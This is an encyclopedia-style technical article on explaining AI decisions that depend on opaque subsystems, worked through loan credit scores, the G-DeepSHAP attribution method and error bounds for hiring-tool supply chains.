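# Explainable AI systems that rely on opaque subsystems

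## What it means for an explainable system to rely on an opaque one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by the results. Most of its methods deal with one model at a time, but working systems often combine several. People may be able to follow every step of one part while another part, on which it depends, gives an answer without showing how it was reached. An explanation of the readable part then covers only some of the process that leads from the facts to the decision.

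### A points table with one bought-in line

The hypothetical points table below, for a small lender, shows the problem. An applicant needs 4 points to get a loan.

| Line | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least three times the monthly payment | +2 | 2 |
| Two years or more at the same address | +1 | 1 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | −2 | 0 |
| Credit score of 700 or more, from an outside firm | +3 | 0 |
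| Total | | 3 |

The outside firm returned a score of 640, so the applicant gets no points on the last line and misses the loan by one point. Anyone can redo the sum by hand. Real tables look much the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Each of its five lines adds or subtracts one point, and the totals correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

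The points table is the *outer system*. People can follow its reasoning, and it passes a subtask to another model. The firm's scoring model is the *opaque subsystem*. The lender uses its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them. The *handover* is the point where the subsystem's output enters the outer system, and the form the output takes there. In this case the output is a single number, but in others it may be a label or a page of text. An *explanation chain* joins an account of why the score was 640 to an account of why 640 led to a refusal.

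An applicant who asks why she was refused a loan is asking both how the table used her credit score of 640 and why her score was 640. The table fully explains how the score was used. It also shows something the lender may not advertise. The other three lines add up to 3 at most, which isn't enough for approval, so nobody gets a loan without a score of 700. The credit score looks like one line among four but is in effect a veto. The table doesn't explain why her score was 640, although a letter that reads "refused because of a low credit score" sounds as if it answers both questions.

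American lending law treats explaining a refusal and explaining the credit score used in it as separate duties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. A separate statute requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used, along with the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's score (Federal Register, 2011). Under the comment, disclosing those key factors does not satisfy the lender's duty to give its own reasons.

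Some developers openly limit their explanations to each component's inputs and outputs. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) does this for software that answers questions by sending them through several components, because many AI methods are hard to explain properly. A record of inputs and outputs helps a developer find the component where an error first appeared, but it doesn't explain why the error occurred.

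### Opaque, complicated, secret

Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from models that are opaque because their owners keep them secret. The two kinds need different remedies. Publishing every number inside a large neural network would barely help readers understand it, but COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, would probably be understandable if it were published. Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and only trade secrecy makes it a black box. Secrecy makes a model opaque only to people who cannot see inside it, so a scoring firm's staff may understand a model that is opaque to the lender using it.

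Size alone does not make a model opaque. A rule book can be very long while the rule that settles any one case is short. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that readers cannot understand even a simple weighted sum once hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, although they can inspect every weight.

The most direct way to avoid opacity is to use a model that people can read as it stands. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that a simple model is its own best explanation. Rudin's main example is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it has about the same error rates as COMPAS,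 which needs more than 130 inputs.

### Explanations that arrive afterwards

When no readable model is available, researchers fit an explanation to the opaque one from outside. Most such methods produce *attributions*, numbers that measure how much each input moved the output. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) observe in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* that people want to know why the model gave a particular output, but these methods instead report how much each input contributed to it.

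Ribeiro and his co-authors devised LIME, one of the two best-known methods. To explain the score of 640, LIME would make thousands of copies of the applicant's file, each with some entries blanked out, and run every copy through the scoring model. It would then fit a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real file most heavily, and give the weights in that sum as the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need to run the model many times. Ribeiro and his co-authors used 15,000 samples per explanation in their experiments, and a lender that buys scores one at a time is unlikely to be able to run the model that often.

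The other method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee and uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It compares the applicant with a *baseline*, usually the model's average output. If the average score is 710, learning only that this applicant has paid late might lower the expected score to 670, and learning only that her credit history is short might lower it to 700. Learning both lowers it to her actual score of 640, because the two facts reinforce each other. Late payment therefore lowers the score by 40 points if it is considered first and 60 if second, while the short history lowers it by 10 if first and 30 if second. Shapley values average over all the orders, which gives 50 points for late payment and 20 for the short history. These add up to the 70 points between 710 and 640.

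Changing the baseline changes the numbers for the same applicant. The CFPB accepts at least two baselines for American refusal notices: the average of all applicants and the average of those who only just passed.

Rudin argues that any explanation fitted to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and her argument is close to a proof. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and seek only an explanation that holds for cases similar to the one being explained. They also report the likely error for those cases. That is a fair answer to Rudin when the explanation is for a single applicant, as long as nobody reads it as a description of the model in general.

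The error is hard to measure. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild each model's predictions from the explanation alone, on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. The best method depended on whether the inputs were related to one another. SHAP did best on real data with related inputs, but lost narrowly to an older method based on average effects where the inputs were independent. Some established measures also scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than the intact one, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify the quality of explanations.

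### A faithful explanation and a correct output

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. Neither means that the output is correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition of faithfulness that includes a specific warning against confusing it with a sound argument for the true answer.

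Ribeiro and colleagues constructed an example of a faithful explanation for a wrong output. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. The explanation was accurate, and it was useful because it exposed the classifier's flaw. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards.

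In the opposite case, a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record alone, and is right about a particular man. Both inputs correlate with race in the data Rudin knows, so a second model could reproduce most of the first one's outputs using the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. The prediction is correct and the explanation agrees with it, but the first model did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model including race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race, which is hard for outsiders to check because the model is secret.

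Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, since it can carry legal consequences. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations people wrote and attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that sounds right, but does nothing to tie that text to the decision.

### Making one explanation out of several

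Even if every part of a system came with a decent explanation, someone would still have to combine those explanations into one. *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub, 2023) argues that when two or more AI subsystems work on a common problem, the overall explanation has to be derived from the explanations of the subsystems. How to derive it depends on how the parts fit together. They may run in sequence, as the credit score and the points table do. They may run in parallel, with a further stage merging their results, for instance by a vote. Or a master system may contain another system and call it many times while it runs.

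The DFKI paper proposes an "Explanation Mixer" for the sequential and parallel arrangements. Each subsystem writes its explanation into a shared store, and the mixer combines these into a single account for the user. The paper leaves open where the inner explanations would go for embedded subsystems, and how to combine explanations of different kinds, such as a heat map over a photograph and a written rule. There was no working system to test. The paper's two examples of existing work, on object recognition for self-driving cars and on predicting river flow, each explained only part of the hybrid system.

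The proposal also assumes that each subsystem provides an explanation. If the scoring firm sends only a score of 640, the mixer has just one explanation and nothing to combine it with.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, set a stricter requirement. They divide a model into pieces and require, for each piece and each join between pieces, a claim about what it does and evidence that the claim is true. Suppose one piece of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both pieces still does not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. An opaque subsystem is a piece that lacks a supported claim about what it does, and good explanations of the neighbouring pieces do not supply one. They present this only as a sufficient test, however, so a system that fails it may still be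 explainable in some other way.

Their definition of an explanation also includes a purpose and an audience, which somewhat weakens the DFKI claim. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats identical files identically needs only the table and the scores that entered it. The claim holds as stated for an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again, because she needs the whole chain.

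### Five steps at 95%

A chain of explanations can be less faithful than the explanation of any single step. Suppose a chain has five steps, each faithfully explained in 95% of cases, and counts as faithful only when all five explanations are. If the failures are independent, the chain is faithful about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774).

Independence is an assumption that usually goes unchecked. *Odds Law* (2026) proves limits on the reliability of any sequence in which every step must succeed, whether or not the steps fail independently. The sequence can be no more reliable than its weakest step, and no less reliable than 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. For five steps at 95%, that means between 75% and 95%. With 100 applicants, the best case is that the same five get a bad explanation at every step and the other 95 get a sound chain. In the worst case, each step fails for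 five different applicants, so 25 end up with a broken chain.

So 77% is close to the bottom of the range, and the figure rises if failures cluster. Some evidence suggests that they do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that language models reasoning step by step had an error rate of 8.9% right after an error and 3.1% right after a correct step. Those errors were in the work itself, not in explanations of it, but if one explanation method fails on an unusual file, the next may well fail on it too.

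The same multiplication applies to ordinary reliability. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that one kind of order to a medical-records system succeeded in 97.08% of attempts. Five such orders in a row would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%. Rudin applies the idea to the COMPAS questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms contain an error before any model uses them.

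The sum gives every step equal weight, but the steps are seldom equally important. An applicant with too little income and heavy debts gets at most 2 points, whatever her credit score, so a false account of that score would not weaken the explanation of her refusal. But the score decided the outcome for the applicant with 640, and a false account of it would invalidate almost all of the explanation.

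It also ignores repairs. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step with a check behind it. Let p be the chance that the step is right, c the chance that the check catches an error, r the chance that a caught error gets repaired, f the chance of a false alarm on correct work, and b the chance that the needless "correction" spoils it. The reliability of the step is then

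p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose each step in a chain of five independent steps is correct with probability p = 95%, so the whole chain is correct 77% of the time. A check that catches 80% of errors and repairs three quarters of those it catches, but also flags 5% of correct work and spoils one fifth of what it wrongly flags, raises each step to about 97% and the chain to 86%. If the same check flags 20% of correct work and spoils two fifths of that, the chain drops to 60%. Checking improves accuracy only when (1 − p)cr > pfb, where c is the share of errors caught, r the share of caught errors repaired, f the share of correct work flagged, and b the share of that flagged work spoiled. When steps are already usually correct, a check that often raises false alarms can easily do more harm than good.

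The 77% figure looks too high for two further reasons. It covers the five parts but not the connections between them, and "faithful 95% of the time" has no meaning unless the cases are specified. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) states a condition under which accurate explanations of the components guarantee an accurate explanation of the whole, but the interpreter chooses how to measure accuracy. An explanation that fits everyday inputs may fail when someone deliberately alters an input to see the effect.

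### What to do about an opaque step

Rudin advises removing the opaque step. She had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and she suggests a rule against deploying one where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her case is strong for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. It is weaker for images, where she grants that neural networks brought major gains, and her advice is of little use to a lender that has neither the scoring firm's data nor its model. If the opaque step stays, the options are to explain it, bound how often and how badly it errs, or check each output.

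An opaque subsystem can be explained with LIME, SHAP or reasons from its supplier, but the calculated losses along the chain still apply. Designers who control the subsystem can go further by training its network to report *concepts*, properties with ordinary names such as "has striped wings", and having a readable rule decide from those. People can then try an *intervention*, replacing a reported concept with its true value to see how the decision changes. However, a concept's numerical value may carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call *leakage*. Fixed rules may also reach the correct answer from concepts that do not match their names, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

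Bounding the error does not involve examining how the subsystem works. The lender looks at several thousand past loans, counts how many borrowers with scores above 700 failed to repay, and works out what those failures cost. This can justify using the score as a policy, but it doesn't explain why this applicant scored 640, and the justification holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine but nothing about the patient. Such a network's error rate at one hospital would be a poor guide to its error rate at another with different equipment.

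Checking each output requires a *checker*, a program or person that can test the answer without knowing how the subsystem arrived at it. For example, if an opaque program outputs the factors of a large number, the checker can multiply them to see whether they are correct. A credit score is hard to check because it predicts whether someone will repay, and the lender has to decide before anyone can know. When deciding, the lender can check only whether the firm scored the right person's file and whether the entries in it are true, which would catch a mistyped debt but not a fault in the scoring model.

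## A loan decision that uses credit and fraud scores from other firms

When an applicant asks why her credit score was low, only the scoring firm can answer. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposes a method, G-DeepSHAP, that lets the lender and the firm answer together while each keeps its model private. It extends SHAP from one model to a chain of models. In the paper's main example, a bank feeds a credit score and a fraud score, each from a different company, into its own model of who will repay. Both scoring models are opaque subsystems, and each passes the bank a single number.

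These scores are widespread in American consumer finance. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which the Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker held 3,000 data segments on nearly every consumer in the country and another added three billion records a month. They add that many of the newer scores fall outside the statutes that cover credit scores.

### What the bank can explain on its own

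Suppose a scoring firm computes

score = 2 × (years without default) + (age of account in years)

and the bank computes

output = 3 × score + 2 × income

with income in units of $50,000 and a higher output meaning a better prospect. The applicant has gone 1 year without a default, has a 4-year-old account and has an income of 2. The baseline is an earlier customer with 3 years, a 3-year-old account and an income of 1. Their scores are 6 and 9, and their outputs are 22 and 29, so there is a shortfall of 7 to explain.

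The bank's model is a weighted sum, so each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the two people's values. The credit score gets 3 × (6 − 9) = −9 and income gets 2 × (2 − 1) = +2, for a total of −7. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that her income helped her and her credit score hurt her, but she still won't know what to do about the score.

LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model by sampling) could each explain the whole chain at once, but one institution would need access to every institution's models. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical when the models are trade secrets, and they knew of no other method that could explain a chain split across institutions.

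### Passing the attribution back through the score

Under this method, each firm explains only its own model. The scoring firm compares the same two people and attributes the difference in their scores to its own inputs. Default history gets 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 and account age gets 4 − 3 = +1. These add up to −3, which is the difference between the two scores (6 − 9).

The firm's explanation is in points of score, and the bank's is in points of output. Dividing the bank's attribution to the score (−9) by the change in the score (−3) gives 3 points of output per point of score in this comparison. Multiplying the firm's attributions by 3 converts them to points of output, giving −12 for default history and +3 for account age.

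| Input | Effect on the score | Bank's explanation alone | After passing it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without default | −4 | | −12 |
| Age of account | +1 | | +3 |
| Credit score | | −9 | |
| Income | | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −3 | −7 | −7 |

The applicant now learns that her default history lost her 12 points, more than the shortfall, and that part of her credit file counted in her favour. The bank's explanation had shown only the combined effect, −9.

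Chen and colleagues call this the generalized rescale rule. Let *s* be the applicant's score, *s*′ the baseline's score, *B* the bank's attribution to the score, and *aⱼ* the firm's attribution of the score to its input *j*. The attribution of the final output to that input is

*Aⱼ* = *aⱼ* × *B* ÷ (*s* − *s*′)

The firm's attributions *aⱼ* add up to *s* − *s*′, so the converted ones add up to *B*. If the scoring firm buys a score from another firm, the same step applies again, and Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the total stays the same at every stage of a chain of any length. If two scores use the same input, such as account age, the input's attributions through each score are added together.

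*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) had already used this division inside a single neural network, where each unit passes attributions back to the units that feed it, multiplied by the change in its output over the change in its input. Chen and colleagues saw that the step only requires the attributions in the explanation on either side to add up to the change in output. One firm can therefore use a neural network, another a set of decision trees and a third a weighted sum, and each can apply whatever fast method suits its model. LIME can't be used here because its weights don't necessarily add up to the change.

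The rule is fast, but its results are generally approximations to Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues say they are biased. But they say the rule is exact for a chain made only of weighted sums.

### Why every firm needs the same baselines

An attribution has a baseline even when nobody states one. In his dissertation, *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, Chen (2022) points out that multiplying a weight by the applicant's own value implicitly compares her with someone whose value is zero, although the measure looks neutral. With that baseline, the applicant's poor credit score of 6 in the example would get +18 instead of −9, and would appear as the main thing in her favour.

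When two firms explain one decision, they have to compare the applicant with the same baseline. Suppose the scoring firm picks its own baseline, a customer with 2 years without default, a 3-year-old account and a score of 7. It attributes −2 to default history and +1 to account age, a total of −1. It then divides the −9 it receives from the bank by −1, multiplies its two attributions by the result, and reports −18 and +9. The correct figures are −12 and +3, but both pairs add up to −9, so the bank would not notice the error.

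The firms would have to agree on a list of real or invented people to use as baselines. The bank would need each person's income, and the scoring firm would need each person's default history. The scoring firm gives the bank a score for everyone on the list, and the bank sends back the attribution that its model gives to each score. The scoring firm uses these to convert its own attributions and returns them. With 100 baselines and nine inputs, the bank sends 100 numbers, and the scoring firm returns nine if it first averages the converted attributions over the baselines.

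The method has to compare the applicant with each past customer separately and then average the results. An earlier version compared her with one artificial customer whose every entry was the average, which can give badly wrong results. Suppose the applicant scored 640 and two past customers scored 600 and 780, and the points table gives 3 points for a score of 700 or more. She lost no points compared with the first customer and 3 compared with the second, an average of 1.5. Compared with an average customer, who would score 690, she lost none. Chen and colleagues show the same kind of distortion with photographs. When the baseline was an all-black image, black pixels got almost no attribution, even if the object in the picture was black. They got a good deal more when the baselines were 1,000 random photographs.

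The choice of baselines also changes which question an explanation answers. Chen and colleagues explained one model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex were prominent when they compared him with the general population, but when they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend baselines who resemble the person in unchangeable traits, such as age and gender.

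That advice is sensible for a doctor but risky for a lender. If a model marks women down and the bank compares each woman only with other women, the attribution to sex will be zero for all of them. Anyone using the method to look for discrimination needs baselines from outside the applicant's group.

The exchange also reveals part of each firm's model to the other. In the worked example, the scoring firm can divide −9 by −3 to learn the exact weight the bank gives its score, which is 3 points of output per point of score. The bank can use the same weight to learn how the firm scores account age. An account one year older than the baseline's earned +3, so the firm must give one point per year. Real models are harder to reconstruct than weighted sums, but a firm that returns attributions on thousands of applicants reveals a fair amount about its model.

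### Right totals, wrong parts

Preserving the total doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are right. Suppose a second applicant has 2 years without default, a 5-year-old account and an income of 2, and the baseline is the same. Her score is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, the same as the baseline's, because her default history lowered it by 2 and her account age raised it by 2.

The rule now divides by zero. Chen and colleagues define the result as zero, so both inputs get an attribution of zero instead of the correct −6 and +6. The applicant would be told that her default history played no part in the decision, although one more clean year would have raised her output by 6 points. The rule is supposed to be exact for a chain of two weighted sums like this one. The proof, in the appendix to the version that Chen, Lundberg and Lee posted in 2021 under the same title, cancels the change in score,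 which is invalid when the change is zero. A bank whose model is a weighted sum could avoid the problem by sending its weight of 3 directly, but a bank that uses decision trees has no fixed weight to send.

Exact ties should be uncommon when scores are finely graded, but near-ties are a worse problem. In the points table example, an applicant might have a score of 699 against a baseline of 701. Compared with the baseline, late payments lowered her score by 60 and a longer credit history raised it by 58. She misses the 3 points, so the bank attributes −3 to the score. Dividing −3 by the score change of −2 gives 1.5, and the rule multiplies each contribution by that number. It assigns −90 to late payments and +87 to credit history, although that line of the table can never be worth more than 3 points.

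The true Shapley values for the same comparison are −3 for the late payments and 0 for the longer history, because the late payments alone would have taken her below 700 whatever her history, and the longer history alone would have changed nothing. Averaging over many baselines reduces the error, but one such baseline among 100 still moves the averages by −0.90 and +0.87.

Chen and colleagues describe another rule from the 2017 work on neural networks, RevealCancel, which gives the right answer in both of these examples. It puts the inputs that raise the score in one group and those that lower it in another, computes a Shapley value for each group, and then divides that value among the group's inputs. G-DeepSHAP uses the simpler rule. To use RevealCancel, the bank would have to run its model on two more scores for every baseline, here 641 and 759, and the scoring firm would have to disclose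 them.

A related weakness, which Chen and colleagues concede in general terms, is that their method may violate *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two systems which always give the same output should also get the same explanation. In the example with the points table, exact Shapley values would be −3 and 0 if one firm computed the score and applied the threshold in a single model. If two firms split the same calculation, the rule gives −90 and +87, so the applicant's explanation depends on how the firms divide the work.

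### The home-credit experiment

To test the method on loans, Chen and colleagues used the HELOC data, which contain anonymized applications by real homeowners for credit lines secured on their homes. The task is to predict whether an applicant will repay within two years. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released the data for a public competition on explainable models.

The data included a ready-made score, ExternalRiskEstimate, which Chen and colleagues removed because it was opaque. They used the remaining 22 inputs to build their own chain of simulated firms. In their 2021 version, a "fraud" model got three inputs about when the applicant had opened accounts, and a "credit" model got nine, mostly about late payments and the number of accounts. The "bank" got the other ten inputs and the two scores. The fraud and bank models each consisted of 100 small decision trees, and the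 credit model was a neural network. Nobody could read the bank's model like a points table, so even the outer system needed an explanation fitted from outside.

The chain's test ROC AUC was 0.681, meaning it had a 68.1% chance of ranking a random applicant who repaid above a random one who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. These weak predictions don't invalidate a test of explanations.

The researchers explained predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baselines, using G-DeepSHAP, LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, an older sampling method for estimating Shapley values. They then set the five inputs with the highest positive attributions to baseline values and measured how far the average prediction fell. They did the same with the five inputs with the most negative attributions and measured how far it rose. A method that identifies the important inputs should produce large changes.

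G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, the best performers, and several orders of magnitude faster. It was about ten times as fast as LIME and did much better on the removal test. The other three methods had access to all the models at once, which they would not have among competing firms. In a test on handwritten digits, where a neural network passed its output to a set of decision trees, G-DeepSHAP beat LIME and KernelSHAP and roughly matched IME.

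This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on average, but weaker evidence about any single applicant, since errors like −90 and +87 may barely affect a mean over 1,000 people. All three models, including the "fraud" model, learned to predict repayment, so the experiment provides little evidence about scores made for a different purpose. One research group also ran everything on one dataset, with no separate firms, no disagreement over baselines and no reason to distort the numbers.

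The attributions were partly informative. Those for the bank's model alone gave the two scores great importance. Traced back to the original inputs, the fraud score favoured applicants whose oldest account was many months old, which makes sense. The credit score favoured applicants with few months since their most recent missed payment. Read literally, this means that a recent missed payment made someone look like a better risk. Chen and colleagues use this finding, among others, to check that the attributions are plausible, but they don't discuss the oddity. It may come from how the data are coded. If people who never missed a payment have a placeholder below zero, the model treats that value as a very low number of months. The attribution would then be faithful to the model, but a letter based on it would give the applicant a nonsensical explanation.

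Chen and colleagues suggest that G-DeepSHAP suits debugging and the search for scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, which surely include refusing a home loan, they suggest that it may be better to run exact methods to completion or to use interpretable models. But they note that neither alternative is feasible when separate firms own the models, and they call G-DeepSHAP a promising direction for such cases.

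### What a supplier could get away with

The bank can confirm only that the numbers the scoring firm returns add up to the attribution the bank sent, which was −9 in the first worked example. Suppose that half of the −12 for default history came from the applicant's postcode, which the firm doesn't want to admit using. The firm could report the full −12 under default history, and the total would be the same. Chen and colleagues present the method as a tool against discrimination hidden inside proprietary scores, but it relies on figures reported by the supplier, even if that supplier has something to hide.

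A firm can also pass the same check through carelessness. If it has updated its model since it sold the score, it may explain the new model instead of the old one and divide by the new change in score, and its figures will still add up. The bank would do better to ask for the firm's own attributions before conversion, the −4 and +1, and do the division itself. It could then check that they add up to the difference between the two scores it bought. The bank would also no longer need to tell the firm how much weight it gives the score. However, the firm would have to return a separate set of numbers for every baseline. This check would catch the wrong model version or baseline, but not a false split between postcode and default history.

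Cryptography can close part of that gap. *ExpProof* (2025) applies two standard tools to LIME explanations of confidential models. The firm first makes a commitment, which fixes its model in a sealed form that it can't later alter. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outsider that it carried out an agreed calculation correctly on secret data, without revealing the data. Together, these tools can show that an explanation came from the committed model by the agreed procedure. A version for chains of firms would need a similar proof for an attribution method that preserves totals, and proof that the committed model produced the score. These proofs would not show that the applicant's file was accurate.

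Explaining a model's errors can reveal faulty data that explaining its predictions misses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then switched the weight column from kilograms to pounds in some of the later surveys. Attributions of the model's prediction barely revealed the change. They then added a formula that measures how wrong each prediction was, and passed attributions back from its output. Weight now stood out as a cause of large errors among people who had died, but not among survivors. The model associated higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated figures lowered the predicted risk for survivors, who did in fact live. A bank could use the same approach to detect that a supplier had changed the meaning of a column, but only once it knew which borrowers had repaid.

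Even when the supplier is careful and honest, the method has two problems. To find the effect of one input, it combines some of the applicant's entries with some of the baseline's, which may describe a person who can't exist, such as someone with five seriously overdue accounts but only two accounts in total. The attributions then depend partly on how the model treats impossible applicants. The method also attributes the score only to inputs the model uses. This is reasonable for finding faults, because an unused input gets zero however closely it tracks a used one. But if postcode acts as a proxy for race in a scoring model, the applicant will see an attribution to her postcode and nothing about race.

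### Blaming a supplier, or training one model together

*SETA* (2026) assigns blame for a system's failures to its components, whereas Chen and colleagues assign credit for outputs to inputs. It records how each component behaves in a normal run and in runs with altered inputs, then checks the results against rules for how the outputs should change. For a lender, one rule might be that an extra unpaid debt should never raise a credit score. Each component's share of the blame is its fault score divided by the sum of all components' scores. *SETA* warns that blaming the first component that fails may mislead, and it claims something close to a causal diagnosis only where the rules are sound and complete enough. A lender could use this method to decide which supplier to call, but each supplier would have to let the lender record what happened inside the chain.

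In the worst case, longer chains make attribution harder for any method. *The Deterministic Horizon* derives a minimum error for document-retrieval systems constructed to be difficult, and this minimum rises with the number of stages.

Firms could also avoid the chain by using federated learning to train a single model together without pooling their raw data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) explains a fraud model of this type with a method related to SHAP that tracks how the model's output changes along a path from a baseline to the actual transaction. The explanation covers one model from input to output, so no one has to convert attributions where one model's score feeds into another, but the choice of baseline matters as much as before.

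The variant closest to the bank's situation is vertical federated learning, in which each firm holds different facts about the same people. The bank would contribute incomes, the scoring firm would contribute default histories, and no finished score would pass between them. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* and found that real-world use remains limited and that some common practical situations have few or no workable algorithms. There is also a commercial obstacle, because a scoring firm can sell the same score to hundreds of lenders but would have to train a joint model with each of them separately.

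## A hiring tool built on a chain of suppliers' models

The bank buys scores directly from both firms, but suppliers often have suppliers of their own. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring tool as an example. One firm's program converts a scanned CV into characters, another firm's program extracts the useful text, and a further model predicts how good the candidate is. The hiring tool uses that prediction to suggest whether to hire. The tool is the outer system, and the models behind it are opaque subsystems.

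The tool's developer has to explain each suggestion. It can run its own model as often as it likes but can't do the same with its suppliers' models, so it builds its explanation from the explanations they send with their outputs. Hopkins and colleagues asked how much the result differs from the explanation that someone with access to every model would give. They conclude that the difference grows as the chain gets longer and as each firm uses more suppliers, but their proof supports a narrower claim.

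### Two explanations of the same rejection

The *end-to-end explanation* comes from someone who can run the whole system, from the CV to the final suggestion, and explain it as if it were a single model. The *supply-chain explanation* combines the explanations that the separate firms give of their own models. Hopkins and colleagues treat the end-to-end explanation as the standard and measure how much the supply-chain explanation differs from it.

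Both are *local linear explanations*, which fit a straight-line formula to slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, as LIME does. Each weight is a slope, the change in output per small change in one input. Hopkins and colleagues also count SHAP among these methods, although its baseline may be nothing like the applicant.

The chain rule from calculus joins the slopes. Suppose a supplier rates candidates by

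rating = 2 × (years of experience) + (number of certificates)

and the hiring tool, which also sees the CV, computes

output = 3 × rating + 4 × (years of experience)

An extra year of experience raises the rating by 2, which raises the output by 3 × 2 = 6. It also raises the output by 4 directly, for a total of 10. An extra certificate raises the output by 3. In general, if *h* is the tool's own model, *x* the applicant's data and *sⱼ* the output of supplier *j*, then

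slope of the output in *x* = (slope of *h* in *x*) + Σⱼ (slope of *h* in *sⱼ*) × (slope of *sⱼ* in *x*)

The first term is the direct path from the applicant's data. Hopkins and colleagues include this path when they define the hiring tool, but the chain rule they print adds up only the paths through suppliers. In the example, that would give experience a weight of 6 instead of 10.

The generalized rescale rule, which the bank used, multiplies in much the same way but uses differences from a baseline. With slopes, firms don't need to agree on baselines, and a near-tie between two scores causes no problems. But slopes don't add up to a known total, so the developer can't run the one check that the bank had. They also miss the effect of thresholds. For the loan applicant with a score of 640, no small change reaches the cutoff of 700, so every slope through her credit score is zero, even though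 that score is the reason she was denied the loan.

### How large the error can get

Theorem 1 in the study covers a single line of *d* models, each with one supplier, ending in the hiring tool. It measures error as the expected sum of squared differences between the weights in the two explanations:

error at the tool ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (error of the first supplier) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

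The "first supplier" is the firm at the far end of the chain. Its error passes through the other *d* − 1 models, each of which can multiply it by up to C₃. The second part of the formula covers the new error that those *d* − 1 firms add when they explain their own models. The tool's own error enters as C₄ × 1 because no model comes after it. Its supplier's error passes through one more model, so it enters as C₄ × C₃.

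Whether the bound explodes depends on C₃. The table starts with an error of 0.1 and sets C₄ at 0.1.

| Number of models | C₃ = 0.5 | C₃ = 1 | C₃ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 11.33 |

For four models and C₃ = 1.5, the sum is 3.375 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1.5 + 2.25) ≈ 0.81. With C₃ = 0.5, the bound never goes above 0.2, however many firms join the chain. With C₃ = 1, it grows linearly with the number of firms. Hopkins and colleagues write that a supply chain can amplify error exponentially, but this holds only when C₃ exceeds 1.

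The proof in their Appendix A gives the constants:

C₃ = C₁ + kσ² and C₄ = C₂kσ²

C₁ is an upper limit on the square of the factor by which any model in the chain amplifies a small change in its inputs. C₂ is an upper limit on the squared size of the true explanation at each supplier. σ² is the variance of the error in each weight, and *k* is the number of values each model outputs. So C₃ can exceed 1 because the models are very sensitive to their inputs, because the firms explain them badly, or for both reasons.

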